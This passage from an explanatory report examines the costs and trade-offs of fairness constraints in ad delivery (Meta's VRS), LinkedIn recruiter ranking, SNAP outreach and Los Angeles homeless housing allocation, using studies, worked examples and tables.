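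In this setting, with two equally large groups and a fixed number of showings, statistical parity never reduces clicks by more than half, because a group that loses showings keeps at least the more valuable half of them and the other group loses none. Half is still a large loss for a business, but the worst case for equality of opportunity is much worse. In the simulation, by contrast, statistical parity reduced utility more than equality of opportunity did, because the platform could predict clicks equally well in both groups.

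*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) extends the problem to effects over time. In its model, a lender chooses whom to lend to, and a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. The fairness rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the lending round, so it depends on how loans affect borrowers as well as on who receives them. In a single round, the rule can eliminate almost all utility as the permitted gap shrinks to zero, even if the groups start out almost identical.

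Over many rounds, closing the gap may reduce utility only slightly. Some applicants would probably lose the lender money today but are still likely enough to repay that a loan raises their expected score. A lender who lends to them gets more profitable customers later. This result depends on selection improving people's prospects on average, which is plausible for some loans but less obvious for a single view of an ad. Still, when current selections change the future population, a one-round calculation can overstate the utility lost to fairness.

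### The best available trade-offs

Many rules lie between no constraint and full parity. The Pareto frontier is the set of rules for which neither utility nor fairness can be improved without reducing the other. In the original ten-person example, it runs from 0.34 expected clicks at a shuffle distance of 50%, through 0.33 at 25%, to 0.30 at zero. A system that splits the showings evenly but chooses people at random within each group would get only about 0.21. Parity accounts for the drop from 0.34 to 0.30, and random selection within groups accounts for the rest.

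Wilms and Heitz proved that the frontier always consists of group-specific thresholds, whatever technique produces the decisions. Its position depends on how probabilities are distributed within each group, what each outcome is worth and which fairness measure is used. Auditors can use the frontier as a benchmark because they can estimate it from those distributions without building a better system. If the system under review falls well short of the frontier, some of its losses are not necessary for fairness. The result covers one fairness measure at a time.

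For statistical parity, the frontier contains only ordinary thresholds, which favour people with higher probabilities. This can change if the measure counts benefits and harms. In Wilms and Heitz's example of a medical treatment with side effects, one group had an upper-bound threshold along most of the frontier, so the treatment went to its members least likely to have the disease.

They also tested an existing algorithm, designed to balance accuracy and fairness without access to group membership, on a standard dataset for predicting income. When it reduced the gap, it behaved as though it had a different threshold for each group, because other features revealed enough about group membership. They offer this as a single example, but the VRS works in a similar way. Raising a bid lowers the click probability an ad needs to win, so the VRS in effect gives under-served groups a lower threshold.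 Because its multiplier is fixed and it relies on estimates of group membership, it probably loses more utility than the frontier requires.

### Do predicted clicks measure anyone's benefit?

The ad examples so far all measure value in clicks. That is reasonable for the platform if it charges by the click. But the landlord wants a tenant and the people who see the ad want somewhere to live, and clicks may be a poor guide to whether either gets what they want. In Corpus and Koenecke's campaigns, men clicked more often but were no more likely to go on to use the website.

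The choice of measure can turn the cost of parity into a gain. Suppose a click from someone in B is worth twice as much to that person as a click is to someone in A, perhaps because people in B have fewer other ways to hear about flats. The original ten-person example then looks like this:

| Showings to A and B | Expected clicks | Benefit if B's clicks count double | Benefit if every view counts equally |
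|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 4 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 4 |

Parity reduces the platform's clicks by 12% but raises the recipients' benefit by about 21%. It remains the best split as long as a click in B is worth between 1.6 and 3 times as much as one in A. The last column follows Baumann and colleagues, who measure users' utility by the number of people who see the ad. They assume that everyone benefits from seeing a job or housing opportunity, whether or not they click. By that measure, moving a showing from one group to another doesn't change users' total utility, and users are harmed overall only if fewer people see the ad.

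Counting views has its own weakness, because some people who see an ad will not understand it or be able to use it. Quaresmini and colleagues therefore give each user a separate probability of understanding the ad. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of their own experience. A health campaign might fail a group by never reaching it, or by repeatedly reaching it with a misleading message. Their model rewards the platform when a user understands the ad and penalises the platform when a user misunderstands or never sees the ad.

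To motivate the model, they analysed British surveys about AIDS advertising from 1986 and 1987. Respondents who had seen the campaign reported moderate or no change in their behaviour more often than substantial change. This is a reason to doubt that more exposure always means more benefit, but the evidence is weak because the data are correlational and the campaign reached some groups much more than others.

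The simulation cannot show how much understanding matters, because Quaresmini and colleagues chose the probabilities of understanding and the size of the rewards, and they acknowledge that no data were available to estimate them. They also gave these terms little weight. With their standard settings, understanding and exclusion together could add at most 0.003 to the value of showing someone the ad, compared with at least 0.03 for the other ad. The finding that fairness lowers utility by at most about 2% is therefore mainly about the platform's earnings. To measure understanding directly, the researchers propose an experiment in which people would see different versions of an ad and then explain it in their own words or apply it to a realistic situation.

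Predicted clicks can also differ from actual clicks. A platform learns how people respond only when it shows them an ad, so it has less chance to correct its predictions for a group it rarely serves. Suppose the two people in B most likely to click have true probabilities of 0.08 and 0.07, not the predicted 0.06 and 0.05. The best four showings would then produce 0.35 expected clicks, and an even split would produce 0.34. Parity would reduce expected clicks by about 3%, but the platform would still estimate the loss at 12%.

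## What did Meta's system cost in practice, and who paid?

Meta has published figures on how much the VRS narrows the gap, but not on how it affects the price of an ad. Guidehouse receives no information on costs either. The best available evidence comes from Imana and colleagues, who bought ads on Meta's platforms as ordinary advertisers and ran each one with and without the VRS.

### The same ad, run twice

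The VRS applies when an advertiser labels an ad as being about housing. Imana and colleagues took ads that had nothing to do with housing and ran one copy of each with the housing label and one without. They didn't use housing ads because Meta requires the label on those and may reject an unlabeled ad and the advertiser's later ones.

The researchers used six ad designs. They expected the one for a hair product to go mostly to Black women and the one for golf to go mostly to white men. Two were for higher education, where earlier research had found biased delivery. The other two were for insurance and financial products, which Meta planned to bring under the VRS in January 2025.

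The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records. Each list contained 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and Meta matched the names to user accounts. Meta tells advertisers the gender and media market of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers therefore took Black voters from some markets and white voters from others, and used the market to identify each viewer's race.

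Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, with clicks as the bidding goal. The ads received about 1,500 impressions on average and at least 1,100 each, so all of them had enough impressions for the settlement's targets to apply. Testing six designs separately for race and gender on three sets of audiences gave 36 pairs.

### The gap narrowed for race

The shuffle distance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. For gender, 15 of the 18 ads were within 5% even without the VRS, so there was little to correct.

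These distances depend on a baseline that outsiders can't see. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of all the ads that ran with the VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This is circular, because if the VRS had given Black users 30% of the impressions for every ad, they would have put the baseline at 30% and found almost no gap.

A separate check supports the estimate. Meta was able to match some groups' names to accounts more often than others, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black and 45% male. These figures don't come from ad delivery, and they are close to the estimated baseline. But they count each person equally, while Meta weights people by how many ads they have seen, so the check works only if the groups use the platforms about equally. Without the VRS, it's also hard to explain why ads for hair products and golf reached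 such similar audiences.

Meta has extended the VRS to employment and credit ads, so Imana and colleagues also ran the hair ad with those labels. The table shows the results for three audiences, with the gap measured from the estimated baseline of 42%.

| Label on the hair ad | Black share of impressions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
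| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points |

The employment and credit labels seem to have made little difference, and every ad with those labels stayed above the 10% threshold. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for these ads and may use looser ones. The result comes from a single ad design, so it can't establish how the system performs for employment and credit ads in general, but it is evidence against assuming that the system works as it does for housing.

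### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the version with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. The second figure mostly follows from the first, because reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same $20 raises the cost per person by about 11%. Averaging over pairs can account for the rest. An advertiser would have to spend about $22.40 instead of $20 to reach as many people as before.

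Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the six pairs for the hair ad, where they expected the VRS to have the most to correct. In four pairs, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. The researchers interpret this as levelling down, which Baumann and colleagues had predicted from simulations.

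The evidence for levelling down is weaker than "four of six" suggests, because three of the four pairs compared men with women. The VRS corrects for race and gender together, and the hair ad's racial gap was large. If correcting that gap made the ad more expensive overall, both men and women would see less of it, even if white users saw more. Only one pair shows a loss for both Black and white users.

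That pair is also rather extreme. White users received 35–40% of the hair ad's impressions without the VRS and 56–57% with it. If reach divided in roughly the same way, the number of white viewers could fall only if total reach fell by nearly 30%, three times the study's average drop. The VRS may have been unusually expensive in that case, or the two audiences may have differed in price by chance.

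### How much weight can the experiments bear?

The doubts about the baseline don't affect the cost results, since Meta reports reach and spending directly. Other features of the design do matter.

The two copies of an ad ran on different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other. Imana and colleagues drew the audiences at random and repeated each pair three times, so these differences should roughly even out in the average, but they are a bigger problem for single pairs, including the one just described.

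The housing label turns on the VRS and also applies Meta's audience and product restrictions. These restrictions probably don't explain the narrower racial gap, because the employment and credit labels apply them too and barely changed the audience. They could still affect the cost. Another possible influence is automatic placement, which lets Meta choose whether an ad appears on Facebook, Instagram or elsewhere. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) identifies this setting as a source of imbalance between ads that advertisers want to compare. It would be useful to compare the cost of the same ads under the housing and employment labels, but Imana and colleagues report only the audiences for that comparison.

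The effect of the short runs is harder to assess. Timmaraju and colleagues found that results usually take two weeks to stabilise, but these ads ran for a day. Imana and colleagues saw the VRS take effect after a few hours, so it had only the rest of the day to make up for the early skew. A longer campaign would give it more time, which might reduce the advertiser's cost. But many real campaigns are small, and the settlement's targets apply to any housing ad with at least 300 impressions.

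Finally, the researchers chose ads that they expected to skew. A typical housing ad may need less correction, which would cost less. The 12% figure is therefore better evidence that the VRS can raise costs than of how much it raises them for the average landlord. Meta could settle the question by publishing costs from its own randomised test, but it doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the study.

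### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler way to balance an audience. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person.

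One likely reason is that each campaign can still go to the people in its group who are cheapest to reach or most likely to click. This approach is probably closer than the VRS is to the group-specific thresholds that lose the least utility.

But the comparison favours budget splitting in two ways. First, the split campaigns used people's race from voter records, while the VRS relies on estimates. Second, the researchers report the split campaigns' reach and cost but not their shuffle distance, and they warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. Even a perfect 50/50 split between Black and white users would be 8 points from the estimated baseline of 42% and 58%, which would meet the 10% threshold but miss the 5% one. Dividing the money 42/58 would be a better starting point, with adjustments for any difference in price.

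*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on this study, says that the VRS raises advertisers' costs unnecessarily. The experiments make this plausible, but they don't show that Meta could match the split campaigns' results without knowing people's race.

### An earlier test with votes as the outcome

Gelauff, Goel and colleagues had already developed a more elaborate form of budget splitting in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes* (2020). They advertised participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund, in Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina. They wanted the people who voted, not just those who saw the ads, to resemble the city's population. A survey after the vote recorded voters' demographics.

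The researchers first used Facebook's own targeting categories. A campaign aimed at people with an interest in African American culture got only 21% of its votes from African Americans, who made up 37% of Durham's population. It also produced fewer African American votes per dollar than a campaign aimed at everybody. When the researchers instead uploaded a list of African American voters, the African American share of votes rose to 69%, and a similar list in Greensboro produced 70%.

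Even with accurate lists, the budget was hard to divide. In Greensboro, votes per dollar differed by a factor of more than six between the African American list and the list of everyone else, so equal spending would have produced very unequal turnout. Balancing race and age also left a large gender gap. Women were 55% of the second list but cast 86% of its votes.

Splitting a campaign into smaller ones also raised the average cost per click. Gelauff and colleagues replaced one campaign of about $100 a day with four of $25, each aimed at a random quarter of the same list. When they went back to the single campaign, it performed about as well as before, so the increase was not due to people getting tired of the ad.

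This seems to conflict with the later result, in which four $5 campaigns did better than one $20 campaign that used the VRS. However, the later study didn't compare split campaigns with an ordinary campaign, and it measured people reached instead of clicks. Both results could be right if splitting raises costs and the VRS raises them more. Facebook's pricing may also have changed between the two studies.

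Because of the cost of small campaigns, Gelauff and colleagues wrote an algorithm that sorts many demographic groups into a few campaigns and sets a budget for each. They assumed that the platform divides a campaign's spending among groups in known proportions, and simulated the algorithm for 12 combinations of race, age and gender in Greensboro.

| Minimum share of votes, relative to share of population | Two campaigns | Four campaigns |
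|---|---|---|
| Half | 11 groups, $23.73 per vote | 12 groups, $22.47 per vote |
| 70% | 10 groups, $32.07 per vote | 12 groups, $25.09 per vote |
| All | 9 groups, $43.67 per vote | 11 groups, $34.02 per vote |

With four campaigns, each vote costs about 50% more when 11 groups get their full share than when all 12 groups get at least half of theirs. The simulation leaves out the extra cost of small campaigns, so it probably overstates the advantage of four campaigns over two. Some of its inputs are also based on very few votes, and the researchers counted one survey for any group that had produced none.

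### Who could split a budget?

An advertiser needs a list that records each person's group, enough matches between that list and the platform's users, and permission to target by group. Public voter records made this possible in North Carolina, but they leave out anyone who hasn't registered. A US landlord can't do this because of Meta's targeting restrictions.

Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets on the advertiser's behalf. Meta already offers tools that distribute a budget automatically, and it estimates race for the VRS. The landlord would set one budget as usual, and Meta would run the separate campaigns. Splitting budgets would be much easier to explain than a neural network that adjusts bids.

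Budget splitting would also use race more directly. The VRS never looks up a user's race before deciding on a bid, but a campaign for Black users needs a list of them. If Meta drew up that list with BISG, it could contain many white users, judging by the North Carolina error rates, and part of the money would go to the wrong group. Sorting people explicitly by race would probably also be harder to defend in court, particularly since the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. An independent test of budget splitting with estimated race would show how much of its advantage remains.

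### Who pays when the bid goes up?

In the experiments, the advertiser spent the same amount with and without the VRS, but fewer people saw the ad with it. A landlord can pay more to reach as many people as before. If the landlord's budget is fixed, people looking for a home are worse off instead, because fewer of them see the ad. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta passes the cost to advertisers, but they could not observe Meta's revenue from other ads, so they can't rule out that the company bears some of it too.

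How the cost is divided depends partly on how Meta sets prices. In the earlier auction, the landlord's bid was worth 5 cents per showing, the furniture shop's was worth 6, and each ad had a quality score of 1 cent. If the winner pays the smallest amount that would still have won, the shop pays 5 cents without the VRS.

With a multiplier of 1.3, the landlord's ad wins instead. It needed a bid worth 6 cents to match the shop, but the landlord offered only 5. The table lists three possible ways to charge for the showing.

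| Pricing rule | Landlord pays | Change in Meta's revenue | Showings for $20 at this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord pays the full amount needed | 6.0 cents | +1.0 cent | 333 |
| Landlord pays no more than the original bid | 5.0 cents | None | 400 |
| Multiplier works as a discount | 4.6 cents | −0.4 cents | 433 |

Under the first rule, the landlord pays more than the showing was worth to them and Meta earns more than it would have from the shop. Under the third, the landlord needs to offer only 6 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 4.6 cents, and Meta covers the difference. The shop loses the showing in every case. Timmaraju and colleagues don't explain how the multiplier affects what advertisers pay.

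Downward adjustments can raise costs under any of these rules. Suppose the cinema is the landlord's only rival for another user, and its total is 4 cents. The landlord would normally win that showing for 3 cents, but loses it after a downward adjustment. The landlord's money then goes towards showings like the first one, which cost at least 4.6 cents.

Imana and colleagues suggest changing how Meta calculates prices for opportunity ads, so that the platform bears part of the cost. They also suggest requiring that an ad receive at least as many impressions as it would have without the VRS. Ebadolahi asks for compliance costs to be visible to advertisers and as low as possible. Advertisers currently can't see whether the VRS changed a bid or what the change cost.

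### Could fairness increase the platform's revenue?

*Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* (Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay, 2021) argues that a platform can earn more by showing opportunity ads equally across groups. Its model has two advertisers, such as an employer and a retailer, competing for the same users. The employer values everyone equally, while the retailer values one group more. Each advertiser's share of the views in a group equals its share of the spending on that group.

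Suppose there are 100 women and 100 men, each with one ad slot. The employer values every view at 3 cents. The retailer values a view by a woman at 4 cents and a view by a man at 1 cent. The model's formulas give these results for three policies.

| | No restriction | Equal treatment | Equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who see the job ad | 42.9 | 39.1 | 54.5 |
| Men who see the job ad | 75.0 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
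| Platform's revenue | $2.46 | $2.35 | $2.73 |
| Employer's profit | $2.24 | $2.30 | $1.79 |
| Retailer's profit | $1.37 | $1.53 | $1.03 |

Equal treatment, which requires the employer to spend the same amount per person on both groups, widens the gap in this example. Without restrictions, the employer spends 73 cents on women and 56 cents on men, because the retailer competes harder for women. Under the rule it spends 61 cents on each, so it reaches fewer women. The rule widens the gap whenever the employer values a view at more than the geometric mean of the retailer's two values, which is 2 cents here, and narrows it when the employer values a view at less than that. The journal version of *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* warns that equal bidding can be counterproductive for this reason.

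Equal exposure keeps that rule, and the platform also promises that if women still see the job ad less often than men, it will raise the employer's bid or budget for women until the rates match. The retailer then gains nothing by outspending the employer on women, since the platform would cancel out the advantage. The retailer cuts its spending on women from 98 to 62 cents and raises its spending on men from 19 to 62 cents. The employer now faces more competition for men and spends more too. The promise alone changes the advertisers' spending, so the platform never has to raise the employer's bid or budget.

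In the model, the platform never earns less revenue under equal exposure than with no restrictions. In the table, its revenue rises by 11%, while the employer's profit falls by 20% and the retailer's by 25%, so the advertisers pay for equal exposure, as in the VRS experiments. Women see the job ad more often and men see it less often, and the total number of views falls from about 118 to 109. In the model, total views fall whenever the retailer values the groups differently. *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes the result as one where everyone benefits, which the table doesn't support.

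Meta may not see the same gain, because the model's assumptions don't fit its auction very well. The advertisers in the model know each other's values and can't move to another platform when their profits fall. They can also spend as much as they like, whereas the landlord may have a fixed budget. In the model, the gap comes only from competition for users, not from the platform's own predictions about who will click.

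The weakest part of this argument is probably the retailer's reaction. The retailer has to know that spending more on women will trigger a boost for the job ad. On Meta, a shop competes with many advertisers at once, usually through automatic bidding, and may never notice what happens to job ads. If retailers don't react, the platform still has to provide the boost, and someone has to pay for it.

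## Do the same costs arise in recruitment, benefit outreach and housing for homeless people?

When Imana and colleagues ran ads under the VRS, the same budget reached fewer people because every extra showing required outbidding another advertiser in an auction. Recruiters' searches and housing waiting lists work differently, and a public benefit campaign buys ads but its goal is enrolments, so closing a gap may lead to a different kind of loss in each case.

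| | Recruiter's search | Food-assistance ads | Homes for homeless people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | Candidates who match the search | People who qualify for the benefit | People whom the housing authority has assessed |
| Comparison | Gender mix near the top of the list | Spanish speakers' share of enrolments | Groups' chances of getting a home, or of staying housed |
| Possible loss | Good matches | Enrolments | People kept out of homelessness |
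| Who may lose | Recruiters, and candidates who move down | English speakers who don't hear of the benefit | People who would otherwise have got a home |

### Re-ranking ten candidates

When a recruiter searches LinkedIn, the system retrieves the candidates who match the criteria and sorts them by a score. In 2018 LinkedIn added a step that adjusts the ranking for gender, using women's share of all matching candidates as the target. Recruiter's *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (2018) gives the example of a search that matches 6,500 engineers, 40% of them women, in which case each page of results should also be 40% women.

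The method that Geyik and colleagues describe fills the list from the top. At each place it works out how many people each group should have so far:

minimum = place number × target share, rounded down

maximum = place number × target share, rounded up

If a group is below its minimum, its best remaining candidate gets the place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum. The table applies these rules to invented scores with a target of 40% women.

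| Place | Women required so far | By score alone | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | Man, 0.90 | Woman, 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 | Woman, 0.89 | Man, 0.90 |
| 5 | 2 | Man, 0.88 | Woman, 0.84 |
| 6 | 2 | Man, 0.85 | Man, 0.88 |
| 7 | 2 | Woman, 0.84 | Man, 0.85 |
| 8 | 3 | Man, 0.82 | Woman, 0.79 |
| 9 | 3 | Man, 0.80 | Man, 0.82 |
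| 10 | 4 | Woman, 0.79 | Woman, 0.75 |

The first two places go to men on score. At the third place, the minimum number of women rises to one, so the woman with 0.89 moves ahead of the man with 0.90. The final list has four women instead of three. Its total score falls from 8.65 to 8.60, or about 0.6%, and the man with 0.80 drops from ninth place to eleventh.

Geyik and colleagues prove that this method can always meet the minimums with two or three groups, but it can fail with four. Suppose two groups should each have 35% of the places and two others 15% each. If the two best candidates come from the two smaller groups, one from each, they take the first two places. Both larger groups must then have a candidate in the first three places, but only one place is left.

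### Why LinkedIn's test found no cost

LinkedIn tested the re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom saw re-ranked lists. The share of searches in which every gender met its minimum at every position in the list rose from 33% to 95%. Average skew in the top 100 for the worse-represented gender went from −0.259 to −0.011, or from roughly 77% of its target share to 99%.

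The business metrics, messages sent by recruiters and messages accepted by candidates, each stayed within about 1% of the control group's figure, and neither difference was statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all Recruiter users worldwide. A test of this size would probably have detected a large loss for recruiters. It doesn't show whether women received more messages or got more jobs, because Geyik and colleagues report only totals.

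Several features of the system probably kept the cost low. The correction was modest, since 77% of a 40% target is about 31 women in the top 100, nine short of the target. Everyone on the list had already matched the search, and a candidate who loses a place usually moves down a little but stays on the list. A recruiter can also contact several people from one list, so the exact order matters less than if only the first candidate got a message.

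The choice of baseline also helped limit the loss. If half the ten-place list had to be women, and the next woman's score was 0.70, the total score would fall to 8.48. That loss of about 2% is more than three times the loss with the 40% target. LinkedIn avoided such swaps by basing its target on the candidates who matched the search.

The scores may also have exaggerated the difference between men and women as candidates. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), LinkedIn had found years earlier that its matching algorithms referred more men than women for open roles. The algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter, and men tended to pursue new jobs more aggressively. If part of a score reflects eagerness, a recruiter may lose little by passing over a candidate with a slightly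 higher score.

### What LinkedIn does now

LinkedIn has since changed how it defines fairness. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) separates "equal AI treatment" from "product equity". For recruiter search, equal treatment means predictive parity, which requires that candidates with the same score have the same prospects whatever their gender. If 20% of the qualified candidates are women, a list that is 20% women can meet this requirement, but so can one with few women near the top.

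The framework treats representative re-ranking as a product decision about equity, not as part of the default standard for the algorithm. This explains the awkward result in the ten-place example, where a woman scoring 0.75 ranks above a man scoring 0.80 because of their genders. Fortune (2022) covered the launch of another equity measure, the "diversity nudge", which tells recruiters when their results under-represent a gender and suggests ways to broaden the search. The nudge does not change the ranking, but it works only if the recruiter acts on it.

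Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also accept that predictive parity can preserve an old disadvantage. If members of a group have rarely used the site, the model may give them low scores because it has little data on them. They suggest using perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified, and learning from the results.

It is unclear whether LinkedIn still re-ranks searches by gender. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected results for 78 searches through Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product. They inferred gender from first names, and the results agreed with manual labels 95% of the time. In the searches where they could see nearly the whole list, women were usually under-represented in the first 25 places, but the gap had almost closed by about the 75th place. Exact proportions are impossible near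 the top because the numbers are small, but a shortfall remained after the researchers allowed for this.

Behzad and colleagues conclude from the fading gap that LinkedIn probably still adjusts somewhat for demographics. The fading is weak evidence, because the gap has to fade as a list nears its end. Six of the eight searches that they chose for their nearly complete lists had fewer than 200 candidates, so the top 100 was more than half of the pool. The shortfall in the first 25 places is more informative. Under the 2018 rule, women could never be a whole person short of their target, so LinkedIn has probably dropped or loosened it, at least in Recruiter Lite.

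The researchers also repeated searches on later days and found a difference that a single list can't show. Women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men did, by about 7 percentage points. A woman was therefore somewhat less likely than a man with the same initial rank to still be near the top when a recruiter repeated the search.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's tests for race, which compare candidates in neighbouring places in a ranking rather than measuring representation. If members of a group tend to do better than the candidates ranked just above them, the system has underrated that group. The tests weight people by BISG probabilities instead of assigning each person a race.

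The researchers found no significant sign that one system that ranks members underrated Black, Hispanic and Native American members as a combined group. They don't say whether this system was recruiter search. A list with very few Black candidates could pass such a test if its order matched how well people later did.

### Advertising food assistance in two languages

GetCalFresh, a service run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. It advertises online in several languages. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) found that when ads were optimised for the most enrolments per dollar, disproportionately few Spanish speakers enrolled, because advertising in languages other than English cost more.

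To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the service has $10,000, each enrolment costs $20 through English ads and $40 through Spanish ads, and a third of the eligible people speak Spanish.

| Spent on Spanish ads | English-speaking enrolments | Spanish-speaking enrolments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| $2,000 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| $5,000 | 250 | 125 | 375 |

The last row matches the eligible population and loses a quarter of the enrolments. With constant costs, the loss depends on two numbers:

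share of enrolments lost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + Spanish speakers' target share × (cost ratio − 1))

Here a Spanish enrolment costs twice as much as an English one. If it cost only 20% more, parity would lose about 6%. Every candidate takes up the same space on LinkedIn's list, so swapping one for another loses only the difference in their scores.

Assuming a constant cost per enrolment probably overstates the loss from a small shift. A campaign usually reaches its cheapest audience first, so the last English enrolments may cost nearly as much as the first Spanish ones.

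The loss falls on English speakers who would have enrolled if they had seen an ad. They may be going without food assistance, which is worse than missing an ad for something they can easily find elsewhere. But they are still entitled to the benefit, because the limit is on the advertising budget, and they may hear of it another way. A funder could also avoid the loss by spending more. In the example, about $13,300 would buy 500 enrolments in the right proportions.

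Koenecke and colleagues asked 1,532 Americans from diverse backgrounds about the trade-off. Respondents generally preferred fewer enrolments overall if more Spanish speakers could enrol. This is useful evidence against assuming that a public agency should always maximise total enrolment. It doesn't settle how many enrolments the agency should give up, and people who would lose the benefit might answer differently. The result seems to have had some influence on Code for America, which decided to advertise more to Spanish speakers, according to Modern Farmer's *Making SNAP Recruitment More Equitable Across Language Barriers* (2023).

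Agencies may also be able to change the cost ratio. *Mind the Gap* (2023), a study of who should receive SNAP reminders, points out that administrative barriers may make the groups with most to gain the least responsive to a simple prompt. If an agency sends reminders where it expects the largest effect, some groups improve more than others, which the paper attributes almost entirely to unequal access. Better help with the process or easier interviews could therefore reduce the trade-off.

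The size of the budget also matters. In the same analysis, once there were enough reminders for about a quarter of the population, targeting them improved average outcomes for the groups compared with existing practice.

### Too few homes in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had over 69,000 homeless people and only about 30,000 permanent homes in 2022 (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*). People who want housing answer a survey that scores their vulnerability from 0 to 17. A case manager uses the score to enrol them for a type of housing, such as permanent housing with support services for those with severe needs. Whether they get a home then depends on what is free and whether a landlord accepts them. The authority can later check whether they returned to homelessness, for example within two years.

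Groups can fare differently at each of these stages, so Jo and colleagues define fairness separately for them. Statistical parity in enrolment means that each group has the same chance of being enrolled for each type of housing. A system could meet this standard while choosing the least vulnerable people in every group, so another version compares only people with the same score. For the allocation stage, they ask whether people in each group are equally likely to receive something other than what the case manager recommended. A check on enrolment alone would miss cases that caseworkers have described, in which Black clients received a recommendation but no home because no landlord would take them.

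Fairness in outcomes concerns what happens afterwards, such as whether each group returns to homelessness at the same rate. In 2018, a committee of Los Angeles's homeless authority reported that the system seemed to match Black and white people to housing at equal rates, yet Black people returned to homelessness more often than any other group.

Jo and colleagues prove that fairness in allocation and fairness in outcomes are usually incompatible. Suppose a city has 100 homes for 200 people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. Without one of these homes, 70% of A and 50% of B would be homeless two years later, and getting a home lowers the risk by 40 percentage points in both groups. If each group gets 50 homes, 50 people in A and 30 in B are homeless after two years. To bring both numbers to 40, the city has to give 75 homes to A and 25 to B.

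The total is 80 in both cases, so the city loses nothing by choosing either kind of fairness. This changes if the groups also benefit differently. Suppose a home lowers the figure by only 20 points in A, from 70% to 50%, but still by 40 points in B.

| Rule | Homes for A | Homes for B | Homeless later, A | Homeless later, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people homeless | 0 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
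| Equal allocation | 50 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Equal outcomes | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If nobody got a home, 120 people would be homeless later. The first rule prevents 40 of these cases, equal allocation prevents 30 and equal outcomes prevents 20. Measured by cases prevented, the price of fairness is 25% for equal allocation and 50% for equal outcomes. Compared with the first rule, equal outcomes leaves 20 fewer people homeless in A and 40 more in B.

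Prioritising people by vulnerability doesn't resolve the conflict. Jo and colleagues show that it usually produces unequal outcomes even if the score predicts risk perfectly, because the score doesn't measure how much a home would help. If both groups had a 70% risk, a policy that treated equal scores equally would give each group 50 homes. With the benefits in the table, 60 people in A and 50 in B would still be homeless later. Something like this could be happening in Los Angeles, though a higher risk among Black residents would produce the same pattern.

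More information can make outcomes fairer. Jo and colleagues prove that policies which use group status, along with risk and the expected benefit of a home, are as fair as the available information allows. If two people have the same risk and would benefit equally from a home, only their group indicates which choice would narrow the gap between groups. Many programmes are not allowed to use race in this way. Other personal details can partly replace it, but using them for this purpose invites much the same objection.

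*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) proposes such policies for Los Angeles. An updated version cites a June 2024 count of about 28,600 permanent homes, many of them already occupied. At that time, people who scored 8 or more had priority for permanent supportive housing. This cut-off ignores how quickly new people arrive, so the authority can promise priority to more people than it can house. The proposed policies consider how much each type of housing would help a person, and can include a fairness requirement on either allocation or outcomes. Policymakers and residents in Los Angeles care about both, so their preferences don't settle which requirement to use.

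### When is closing the gap cheap?

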